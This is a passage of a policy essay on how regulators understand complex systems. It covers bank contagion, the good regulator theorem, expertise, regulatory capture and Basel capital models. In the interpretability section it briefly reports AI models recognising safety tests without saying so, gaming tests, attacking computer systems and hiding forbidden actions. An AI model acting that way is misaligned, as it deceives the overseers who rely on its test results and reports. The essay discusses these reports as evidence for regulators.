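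The theory also suggests a remedy that does not require finding the lemons. In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, Zuckerman (2010) showed that if sellers must build their derivatives in a certain mathematical form, where they place the lemons barely affects what the derivatives are worth. A regulator that imposed such a rule would only need to check that sellers had followed the pattern, but it would need someone who understood the problem well enough to write the rule.

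### Why firms' reports do not add up

Disclosure can mislead even when every firm is honest. Suppose banks A, B and C each have capital of 8, meaning each can absorb losses of up to 8 before it fails. A owes B 10, and B owes C 10. A has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and B has a separate 1 per cent chance of failing because of its own business. If a failed bank repays nothing, B loses 10 when A fails, which is more than its capital, so B fails too. C then loses the 10 that B owed it and also fails.

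B truthfully reports a 1 per cent risk in its own business, and C treats this as the risk of lending to B. But B survives only if its own business and A both survive. Its true chance of failing is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3 per cent.

The mistake is far bigger for the system as a whole. If C's own business also has a 1 per cent chance of failing, an official who treats the three reports as independent will put the chance that all three banks fail at 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01, or two in a million. The true figure is 2 per cent, ten thousand times higher, because if A fails, the other two fail with it.

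Hemenway and Khanna (2015), in *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks*, describe a bank's ability to pay its debts as "not a local property", because it depends on whether the bank's debtors pay, and whether their debtors pay them. C cannot see that far, but a regulator with the power to collect everybody's contracts can. In this example, the regulator needs only the two loans, the three banks' capital and the risks in their own businesses. It can then also see a remedy, since B would survive A's default if it held capital of 11, and the damage would stop at B.

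Banking systems contain huge numbers of contracts, and no regulator knows the exact terms and prospects of each one. Stefano Battiston, Joseph Stiglitz and three co-authors modelled the consequences in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (2016). *PNAS Publication* (2016), a summary by Battiston's research centre, FINEXUS, explains how small errors grow. A regulator may be slightly unsure of the recovery rate, the share of a contract's value that a lender gets back when the borrower fails. These errors multiply as losses pass from bank to bank. If the regulator underestimates by 5 per cent the share of a loss that each bank passes on, its estimate of the loss will be about 40 per cent too low after ten steps.

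Battiston and his co-authors analyzed simple networks shaped like a star, a chain and a ring. The more paths a network contained, and the longer they were, the less certain anyone could be about the probability of a systemic default. Even a regulator that knew every contract could badly misjudge that probability because of small errors in most of the figures. The effect would disappear if everyone could predict exactly how much lenders lose in a bankruptcy, but in a crisis those losses tend to be unexpectedly large.

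Uncertainty about whether a bank's failure will spread makes a government more likely to rescue the bank, and banks that expect a rescue take bigger risks. Battiston and his co-authors doubt that more complex regulation would help, because the network itself limits how accurately regulators can estimate risk. Their results come from a mathematical model, which shows how errors can grow but does not measure how large they are in any actual banking system.

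Perfect figures would solve that problem, but a regulator might still be unable to work out the worst case. Hemenway and Khanna imagine a regulator that knows every link between a set of solvent institutions and also knows that the assets they own cannot fall in value by more than a certain total. They prove that finding the largest number of institutions such a fall could bring down is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP.

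The difficulty arises because an institution's value drops suddenly once it falls below a critical level, as investors lose confidence or the institution can no longer pay its running costs. Regulators can use stress tests to calculate what a particular shock would do to the banks, but finding the worst possible shock is much harder. If any 10 of 100 assets might collapse, there are about 17 trillion combinations to try.

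Hemenway and Khanna also studied institutions that own shares in one another. If outside investors hold only 5 per cent of each institution, a small change in one holding can alter another institution's market value by as much as 20 times the change. A regulator that lacks data on just one holding could value the whole system wrongly. This sensitivity requires loops, in which A owns part of B and B, perhaps through others, owns part of A. Finding the worst shock is hard even without such loops.

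Credit default swaps, which pay out if a named borrower fails, create a similar computational difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (2017) attributes this to the swaps' payouts depending on whether other banks fail. The difficulty remains even if the calculation ignores the risk that the seller of a swap cannot pay.

These proofs concern the hardest possible networks, and real ones may be much easier to analyze. Supervisors can still learn a good deal by testing the shocks they consider likely, but a successful stress test does not rule out a more damaging shock of the same size.

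The banks in these models, like Rost's climate model, do not game a test or respond to disclosure. The regulator has complete information about them but still cannot answer the question it cares about. Rost's "complexity opacity" covers part of this problem, but Rost attributes such opacity to an agency's limited capacity for review. More staff could ease that limit but would not make an NP-hard problem tractable. Higher capital requirements and limits on how much banks may lend one another can help, because they reduce the damage from failures that nobody predicted.

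### Carrying systemic risk over to AI

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, try to apply the financial concept of systemic risk to AI. They propose four criteria for calling a risk systemic: the expected damage is large in scale and scope, the harm to society exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, some of the harm may be irreversible, and the system is complex enough for failures to spread unpredictably.

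They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise. One widely used model may fail. Several models may fail together. A model built into a large online platform may create a self-reinforcing feedback loop. Governments, police forces and financial firms may come to depend on models in ways that make those institutions fragile.

A developer's disclosures about its own model mainly concern the first of these levels. At the others, the danger also depends on what other developers have built and on how platforms and institutions use the models. Each developer could truthfully report that its model rarely fails without knowing that its competitors' models fail on the same inputs. An official who combined those reports as if the failures were independent would repeat the mistake made with banks A, B and C.

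The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced individual models. Hacker and colleagues argue that this contradicts decades of research in finance, which looked for systemic risk mainly in interactions. The Act may also leave out serious harms such as large-scale discrimination and falsehoods, because less advanced models can cause them too, and the law may therefore not treat them as specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which imposes its systemic-risk duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform of that size can do widespread damage even with quite simple technology.

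Failures can also cross from one kind of system to another. In *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy*, Shur-Ofry describes the Italian blackout of September 2003. The power loss caused internet failures, which disabled an online system that supervised the electricity network and so made the blackout worse. Railways, healthcare and financial services then broke down too. Shur-Ofry argues that errors by language models could spread similarly. A false statement generated for a web page may reach a hospital's systems, or become training data for later models that repeat it more prominently. Regulators should therefore consider how closely an AI system is connected to others, even if its own use looks harmless, and should worry when many businesses rely on the same few models.

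The comparison with finance is a good guide to where AI regulators should look, but they start with much less information than financial regulators do. The results on banking networks assume that somebody can list the contracts and what each is worth. Dependence on an AI model often leaves no such record. A developer knows which companies pay for access to its model, but not necessarily what they have built with it or who relies on the product. If the developer publishes the model for download, it may not even know who is using it. A regulator could order every developer to disclose everything it knows and still be unable to map who depends on which model.

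## What it means for a regulator to understand a system

A regulator may understand an AI model, the tests its developer ran or the company behind it, even if it cannot determine who depends on the model. Drug and aviation regulators have long had to decide which kinds of understanding to require, and they have chosen differently.

### Four things to understand

A system's mechanism is how its parts produce its behavior. Engineers design an airliner part by part and can trace how a pilot's movement of the controls reaches the tail. Drugs are often less well understood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970, and nobody has yet established exactly how it works. A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is more like lithium than an airliner, because no engineer decided what any one of its billions of weights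 should do.

Someone can know how a system behaves without knowing why, provided they know the conditions under which it behaves that way. For a drug, these include the dose, the kind of patient and the length of treatment. For an airliner, American rules require the structure to bear, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A comparable statement about an AI model would give the version, its instructions and tools, and how often it did something dangerous in a set number of attempts. The conditions are harder to choose for AI because users can type anything, whereas physics limits the loads on a wing.

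Evidence can be poor even when every number in it is accurate. A reviewer of a drug trial asks whether patients were randomly assigned to get the drug, how many dropped out, and whether the company left other trials out of its application. An aviation inspector asks whether the aircraft on the test rig matches the one the factory will build. With an AI model, the tested version may differ from the released one, the testers may have stopped too early, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently.

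The organisation matters because its people can make a well-designed product unsafe. A dirty factory can contaminate a safe drug, and an airline can fail to maintain a sound aircraft. An AI developer decides who may overrule its safety staff and which incidents to report. Regulators also depend on these organisations to learn what happens after approval. Rost notes that the FDA's review of AI medical devices is stronger before they go on sale than afterwards, when it relies much more on manufacturers' own reports.

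### An argument for comprehension

The argument for giving a regulator expert understanding is roughly that judging a risk requires predicting what the system will do. Prediction requires a model of the system, meaning a description from which the regulator can work out what would happen in a case it has not seen. On this argument, a regulator that only collects the firm's documents cannot judge the risk, because the documents do not supply such a model by themselves.

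Some decisions need very little prediction. As Rost points out, a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding its internal architecture. To take Waymo's cars off the freeways, California's DMV needed only reports of what the cars had done and its power over permits. Letting them back on is harder, because the department must judge the risk, which means predicting how the repaired software will handle work zones the cars have not yet driven through. An order to stop also comes too late if the harm is irreversible or spreads faster than an agency can act.

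Regulators need a model to predict what a system will do, but the model need not describe the mechanism. Since 1962, when Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster, American law has required drug companies to show through well-controlled studies that their drugs work, but not to explain how. A trial of lithium, for example, gives the FDA a simple statistical model of about how often certain patients improve on a given dose, which is enough to predict what will happen to similar patients.

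Trials provide little evidence about rare events. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, because at that rate there is about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 3,000 would have it. The problem is worse for AI. Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times without getting a dangerous answer, and customers then use it 100 million times a day. The tests would have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears once in a million uses, and that fault would then occur about 100 times a day.

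Trials also provide little evidence about conditions they left out, so it helps to know how a drug works. Terfenadine, an allergy drug that went on sale in America in 1985, was safe for most people who took it alone. Some who combined it with certain antibiotics or antifungal drugs developed dangerous heart rhythms. Those drugs block the liver enzyme that breaks terfenadine down, so it builds up in the blood. Once researchers knew this, they could predict which other drugs would be dangerous to combine with it, without waiting for patients to try each one. People constantly use general-purpose AI models in conditions that nobody has tested, so not knowing how a model works is a bigger problem for a regulator than not knowing how lithium works.

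### The good regulator theorem

A famous result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, appears to prove that a regulator must have a model of what it regulates. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby stated this conclusion in the title of their paper, which more than 1,700 later works cite, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) defines a regulator as anything that responds to a system to control an outcome. The state of the system, *S*, and the regulator's response, *R*, together determine the outcome, *Z*. Conant and Ashby consider regulation successful when the entropy of *Z* is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

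Suppose a room is cold, mild or hot equally often, and a device can heat it, cool it or do nothing. The right response always leaves the room comfortable. If the device responds correctly to mild and hot rooms but heats a cold room only nine times in ten and does nothing the tenth time, the room stays cold in one case in 30, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.21 bits. If it heats a cold room every time, the entropy falls to zero.

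The proof generalises this. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gave different responses to the same state, and they led to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, so it would not be optimal. Every response that an optimal regulator makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them without changing the outcome. It then follows a rule, written *h*: *S* → *R*, that gives one response for each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

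For the room, the whole model is three rules: heat if it is cold, do nothing if it is mild, and cool if it is hot. It contains nothing about insulation or the weather. Conant and Ashby also concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, but only because they are needlessly complicated, like a device that tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters. Success in their sense doesn't have to be good for anyone, since a device that overheated the room every time would also achieve zero entropy.

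Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the theorem's proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, and that a device that merely copied that state would count as a model. In Wentworth's revised version, the regulator receives some data, decides what to remember, and only later learns which problem it has to solve from memory. Wentworth proves that what it remembers must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, given the data, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

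The result depends on four conditions. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, carry information from the earlier stage to the later one, and store no more information than those decisions require. The later problems must also be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities would change the best decision in at least one of them.

These conditions could plausibly describe an animal or a machine that faces many unforeseen tasks with limited memory, but not a public agency, which makes imperfect decisions, can keep every document and ask for more, and usually chooses from a short list of actions such as approve, restrict or recall. Conant and Ashby also use "regulator" in a different sense. In their example of an airport, the regulator is in the control tower, responding to aircraft as they arrive, rather than at the agency that certifies the aircraft.

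A more recent version of the theorem needs fewer assumptions but proves less about what is inside the regulator. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that whenever an agent can keep a system within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain simple artificial agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. None of these theorems establishes how much a government's inspectors need to know.

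### Contributory and interactional expertise

Whether documents can provide a model of a system depends on who reads them. FDA statisticians can take a company's patient data and redo its analysis, so a good file gives them most of what they need. Other readers may not even know which documents to take seriously.

In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to the gravitational waves, or ripples in space and time, that he claimed to have detected years earlier. To an outsider, the paper looked like a potential Nobel-winning discovery. But when the sociologist Harry Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it. As Collins (2016) explains in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, they ignored Weber because he had so little credibility left.

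Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the skill to do the work of a field, such as building a detector or training an AI model. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language and judgement without the skill to do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that people can acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, and can then make technical judgements as good as the practitioners' own. They think it makes peer review possible and that managers of technical projects also rely on it.

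Collins tested this on himself. He had spent about a decade among gravitational-wave physicists but could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. A physicist in the field put seven technical questions to Collins and to a second physicist. Nine more specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. Collins had some help, because the test excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited out obvious signs of personal style.

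By 2015 Collins was going to only about one physics meeting a year, and he set up another test to see how much he had forgotten. It had eight questions, each marked out of four.

| Who answered | Average score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from two social scientists new to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 17 |
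| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The other physicists and astronomers worked in the same department as the specialists, yet scored little better than the social scientists. Markers who were new to the field could hardly tell any of the groups apart. Very few people took part, but the result is a concern for any agency that relies on clever generalists, because they may not be able to distinguish a sound answer from a merely fluent one.

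Collins's knowledge had also gone out of date without his noticing. He thought the specialists were wrong about why a detector should go underground, then found that his own explanation was about ten years old. To avoid this, a regulator's staff have to keep spending time with the industry, which increases the risk of capture. Collins says he came to like the physicists and their project.

This kind of expertise can help an overseer, as an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish shows. Barish directed LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. He told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise far enough and that the greater length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique that the full-size detectors would need to get enough light. Barish said it had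 not. When Collins asked whether the new configuration could bring new noise, Barish replied, "Of course," though he expected only technical problems that hard work would solve.

Barish's confidence was justified, since LIGO reached its planned sensitivity in 2005. Collins's question was still a good one, because it exposed a difference between what the team had tested and what it was going to build. He drew on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, and a regulator may need insiders like that too.

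A regulator mostly needs interactional expertise in the firm's own field, enough to question people who build aircraft, for example, without being able to build one. But to redo a statistical analysis or run a safety test, the agency needs contributory experts in testing, such as trial statisticians or people who can design and run evaluations of AI models.

Rost argues that interactional expertise "starts to run out" for the most advanced AI. Outsiders can reasonably rely on a human expert because other experts check the work and argue about it. A frontier model has no such community, and its track record comes largely from tests that it can learn to game. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of itself, but a regulator can also question developers, independent evaluators and academics, who do check one another's work. Interactional expertise runs out only where these practitioners'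 own knowledge does.

### How far anyone understands frontier models

Knowledge of how frontier models work runs out early. In late 2025 *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of Claude's developer, Anthropic, still described it as surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had long aimed to break them down into understandable components and explain how these combine to produce behaviour.

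On 3 December 2026, the interpretability team announced that it was shifting its focus to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has become more urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

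Researchers have made more progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that uses two AI models. One turns a snapshot of the internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. But training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

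Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool helped reveal cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. This finding is well short of an explanation of how Claude works, but it matters to a regulator weighing the evidence, because a good test result means less if the model recognised the test. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

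Like Anthropic, a team at Google DeepMind has changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, describes the team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year.

Some researchers are much more hopeful. Many researchers had concluded that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the small units that make up a model. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata reports that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In the last layer of that kind of image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of easily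 interpretable neurons from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) finds the work well thought through but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to their unpublished architectures. Even if they do, a regulator would still have to work out the system's behaviour from its neurons, and reading the weights was not enough for Burrell's much simpler spam filter.

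### What a regulator can demand

An aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft if the manufacturer cannot explain how its controls work. If an AI regulator applied the same rule to the whole mechanism of a frontier model, no developer could comply, and the rule would amount to a ban. Lawmakers who want a ban should say so rather than present it as a documentation requirement. A regulator can instead require developers to use the best available interpretability tools to investigate specific questions, such as whether a model recognised a safety test, and hand over the results. It should treat those results as leads to check by other means.

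Regulators can gain the other kinds of understanding without a scientific breakthrough. A regulator can require a developer to state how a named version of a model behaves under specified conditions, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. It can ask who chose those tests, how many attempts failed and what the developer left out. It can inspect the company's records and interview its staff to find out who has the authority to delay a release and whether anyone has used it.

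Drug regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works because a well-run trial predicts reasonably well what the drug will do to similar patients. Tests of AI models predict less reliably how the models will behave in later use. An AI regulator that accepts a model without knowing how it works therefore has reason to be stricter than the FDA about the quality of the evidence, and to keep checking the model after its release.

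## How a regulator who understands less is persuaded

Even a regulator that insists on good evidence mostly sees the evidence the firm has chosen. Unlike Milgrom's decision-maker, who could check every claim without effort, a real official may receive an argument that is too difficult to check and then has to decide whether to say so.

The economists Hakenes and Schnabel (2013) modelled how banks can exploit that decision in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*. They wanted to explain why regulators before the 2008 crisis had approved methods that let some banks operate with capital of only 2 per cent of their assets. They took the phrase in their title from another economist, Martin Hellwig.

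### Arguments drawn from an urn

A bank wants to avoid tighter regulation. A good bank has a 0.8 chance of avoiding a crisis, and a bad bank has a 0.2 chance. The bank knows which type it is, but the official knows only that half of all banks are good. Tighter regulation costs society 4.4, and a crisis at a loosely regulated bank costs 10. Leaving a good bank alone therefore costs 2 on average, and leaving a bad one costs 8. The official should leave a bank alone only if the chance that it is good is at least 0.6, because 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Without evidence that chance is 0.5, so the bank has to persuade the official that it is more likely to be good.

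Hakenes and Schnabel treat arguments as balls in an urn. Green balls are arguments against tighter regulation and red balls are arguments for it. A good bank's urn is 80 per cent green and a bad bank's is 20 per cent green. The bank pays for each draw, looks at the ball, and puts it back if it doesn't help. The official sees only one ball, which the bank chooses. Even a bad bank will find a green ball if it keeps drawing. A green ball is therefore informative only because drawing costs money and a bad bank needs, on average, four times as many draws to find one.

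Each ball also has a complexity between 0 and 1, which everyone can see. A bank can read the colour of a ball only if the ball's complexity is no higher than the bank's own sophistication, *S*, which is 0.7 in the example. Suppose for now that the official can read every ball but accepts only arguments with a complexity of at least *k*. This minimum makes acceptable arguments rarer and so harder to find, and bad banks give up the search first. This happens even though a complex argument is no more likely to be green than a simple one.

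If a fraction *p* of a bank's balls are green, each draw produces an acceptable argument with probability *p*(*S* − *k*). The bank searches if it expects to spend less than κ, the amount it saves by avoiding regulation. The cost of a draw varies from bank to bank around an average of χ, following an exponential distribution. The share of banks that produce an acceptable argument is then

1 − exp(−*p*(*S* − *k*)κ/χ).

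Call this share *G* for good banks and *B* for bad ones. If the official starts with a belief φ₀ that the bank is good, Bayes' rule gives the belief after an acceptable argument:

φ₁ = φ₀*G* / (φ₀*G* + (1 − φ₀)*B*).

In the example, κ is 20 and χ is 1. If the official accepted arguments of any complexity, nearly all good banks and 94 per cent of bad ones would produce one, and the official's belief would rise only to about 0.52. If the official requires a complexity of at least 0.432, a good bank needs about five draws to find an acceptable argument and a bad one about 19. Then 99 per cent of good banks but only 66 per cent of bad ones produce one, and the belief reaches the required 0.6.

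### Admitting ignorance and hiding it

Suppose that half the officials can understand arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. If these limited officials care only about making the right decision, they can tell the bank that they will not consider anything more complex, and also lower the minimum complexity they accept by 0.2, from 0.432 to 0.232. The range of acceptable arguments is then as wide as before, so each bank needs as many draws as it did with an able official. The same banks produce an argument, and the limited official decides as well as the able one.

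An official who wants to pass for able has to accept whatever an able official would. If the bank draws a red ball with a complexity between 0.5 and 0.7, it can now bluff by showing it. An able official will recognise the ball as an argument for regulation and regulate the bank, but a limited official cannot read it and leaves the bank unregulated. The bank doesn't know which kind of official it faces, so the bluff has an even chance of working.

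Bad banks gain the most from bluffing because most of their balls are red. Many of them stop searching for a real argument, so a green ball becomes more convincing to an able official. Able officials therefore lower the minimum to 0.327, and limited officials have to copy them. The shares below follow from Hakenes and Schnabel's equations.

| Official | Complexity accepted | Good banks left alone | Bad banks left alone | Share of banks left alone that are good |
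|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, where all officials are able | 0.432 to 0.7 | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Limited, and admits it | 0.232 to 0.5 | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Able, where limited officials hide it | 0.327 to 0.7 | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Limited, and hides it | 0.327 to 0.7 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 51% |

Limited officials who hide their ignorance stop almost no bad banks. Excluding what banks spend on their search, the average cost to society under such officials is about 4.9 per bank, compared with 5 under no regulation and 4.4 if officials regulated every bank. Able officials do no better than 4.4, because they accept arguments that leave them exactly undecided. Hakenes and Schnabel note that society might do better if officials could commit to ignoring the banks' arguments.

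The problem gets worse as banks become more sophisticated. Once a bank's level of sophistication reaches 0.94, an official who is hiding their limitations understands none of the arguments they accept and learns almost nothing about the bank from an argument.

Officials hide their ignorance because their future pay depends on how able they seem. An able official would either accept an argument or refute it, so an official who does neither must be limited. Approving the argument is much safer, because banks that able officials leave alone also fail 44 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for limited officials who bluff. Suppose an employer initially thinks an official is as likely to be able as not. By Hakenes and Schnabel's formulas, after the official approves the argument, the employer will put the chance that the official is able at 43 per cent if the bank fails and 48 per cent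 if it survives. If the official admits to not understanding, the chance drops to zero.

### Doubts about the model

In this model, an official loses nothing by admitting ignorance, because simple arguments are as plentiful and as reliable as complex ones. The official can ask for the same evidence in a simpler form. But some true claims have no simpler form. The patients of Grossman's ulcer doctor, for example, might need medical school to appreciate his work. Similarly, if a bank is safe only because thousands of its contracts offset one another, an official who refuses complex arguments may regulate it needlessly. Even in the model, the official has to understand arguments up to a complexity of about 0.27, because there are too few simpler ones to choose from.

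Hakenes and Schnabel also assume that everyone can see how complex an argument is, so limited officials always know when they haven't understood it. Real officials often don't know. Collins, for example, did not notice that his knowledge of gravitational-wave detectors was ten years out of date. Officials can't admit a gap they haven't noticed, so protecting their careers would not help, though a colleague with more current knowledge might.

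The official in the model considers only one argument and cannot ask a follow-up question, which makes bluffing easier than it would be in a long supervisory review, but a real firm can submit hundreds of arguments at once. The numbers are only illustrative. Regulation costs the bank 20, yet the social cost, which is supposed to include the bank's own costs, is 4.4. The beliefs depend on the ratio of κ to χ, so scaling both down would remove this inconsistency without changing the beliefs.

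Hellwig himself thought regulators failed because banks' new techniques had impressed them so much that they forgot how far a bank manager's interests could differ from the public's. This explanation doesn't involve regulators' careers, and if it is right, they needed more scepticism rather than more job security. Hakenes and Schnabel also leave out several other routes to capture, including friendships with bankers, intimidation by their lawyers and the prospect of a job at a bank.

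### What German banks did with their own models

The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree common standards, gave banks a good opportunity to persuade their supervisors with complex arguments. Its rules require a bank's capital to be at least a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Each loan counts towards those assets at a percentage of its value, called its risk weight. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, used a few fixed weights. It required capital of 8 per cent, so a bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million company loan weighted at 100 per cent.

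Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, the capital a bank needed for a loan depended on the loan's risk weight, and banks could calculate that weight from their own estimates of how likely the borrower was to default. If a bank's model reduced the weight on a €100 million loan to 50 per cent, the bank needed only €4 million of capital. The supervisor had to approve each model, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters that needed constant checking.

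In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) used the German central bank's records of individual loans to test how well this worked. German supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, and only once they felt comfortable with a model's reliability. A large bank's own estimates therefore already determined how much capital it had to hold for some portfolios, while for others it made the same kind of estimate but still used fixed weights.

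In the portfolios with approved models, the actual default rate was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had reported. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that would mean 50 to 100 more defaults a year than predicted. The approved models made larger errors than the models still awaiting approval, although they should have been more accurate because banks had started with the portfolios they knew best.

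Loans in the two groups might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also compared loans to the same company in the same year. Suppose a company has borrowed from two banks, and only one of them has an approved model for such loans. Both banks estimate the chance that the same company will default, so their estimates should be similar. But estimates were systematically lower where a lower estimate reduced the bank's capital requirement.

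The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk. Market power could also explain the higher rates, since a bank with few competitors can charge more for a safe loan. Behn and colleagues tested this by looking at where lowering a risk estimate saves the most capital, which is when the estimate is already low. Banks understated risk most on loans with low estimates, which market power alone would not explain. The gap between risk weights and actual losses was also larger where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves, including how much they would lose in a default.

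*The limits of model-based regulation*, in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (2022), concludes that banks "systematically underreported risk" and that those with more to gain did so more. The evidence that banks took advantage of the rules is strong, at least for Germany up to 2012. But loan data cannot settle whether supervisors approved the models because they were afraid to admit confusion.

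Even an able supervisor could have missed the bias. If a model predicts that 1 per cent of 1,000 independent loans will default each year, the expected number of defaults is 10. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent, there will be about 15. But even if the model were accurate, 15 or more loans would default in about one year in 12 by chance. A supervisor would need several years of data, or many more loans, to be confident that the bank had understated the risk.

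### Rules that need less understanding

One response is for regulators to stop inviting such complex arguments. The best-known case for simple financial rules is *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, written with his colleague Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics by running so that the angle of its gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators of a complex financial system should also rely on simple rules.

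*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) explains when a simple rule can predict better than a complex model. A model's expected squared error is the square of its bias, plus its variance, plus noise that no model can remove. Bias is how far its estimates are off on average, and variance is how much they would change with a different sample of data. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, and a complex model has no bias but a variance of 9. Leaving out noise, the rule's expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5, and the model's is 9. Complex models tend to have high variance when data are scarce, as they usually are for banking crises.

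This argument would hold even if every bank were honest. In simulations of capital requirements, Aikman and colleagues found that simple methods could beat complex ones, especially when data were scarce or the chance of extreme losses was high. Simple indicators were also often better at predicting which large banks would fail in the 2008 crisis. The researchers recommend using simple methods alongside complex ones, a more cautious conclusion than the frisbee analogy suggests.

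One of those indicators was the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets. It ignores risk weights, so a supervisor can use it without understanding any of the bank's models. Suppose a bank has €2 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, which its models reduce to €20 billion after weighting. Its capital looks comfortable at 10 per cent of its weighted assets. But its leverage ratio is 2 per cent, so it would be insolvent if its assets lost more than 2 per cent of their value.

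The weakness of such rules is that they treat safe and risky lending alike. If every company loan needs the same capital, a bank can earn more on that capital by lending to riskier borrowers, who pay higher interest. A leverage ratio even requires as much capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan. *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in October that after the US loosened its leverage rule for large banks, they used the extra room to hold more government bonds. Bowman is hardly a neutral judge of the reform, but her claim is plausible because a rule that ignores risk should discourage banks from holding safe assets.

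A good model avoids this by requiring less capital for safer loans. Arnal and Lannoo (2026) point out in *Do Not Blame Basel* that it also gives banks a reason to measure their risks properly. Uniform weights can also mislead, because loans in the same legal category may carry very different risks depending on the bank's country or line of business.

### The output floor

Arnal and Lannoo defend the output floor, a compromise that the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. Banks may keep their models, but the models cannot reduce risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. In the Committee's example, a bank has risk-weighted assets of 76 under its models and 140 under the standard weights. The floor is 72.5 per cent of 140, or 101.5, so the bank must use that figure. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it needs capital of 8.12, compared with 6.08 under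 its models or 11.2 under the standard weights.

The Committee had reason to distrust the models. In 2013 it asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Differences in the banks' models would have moved a capital ratio of 10 per cent by no more than one percentage point at 22 of them, and by as much as two points in either direction at the rest. A reader comparing two banks' published ratios could therefore have mistaken a difference in modelling for a difference in safety.

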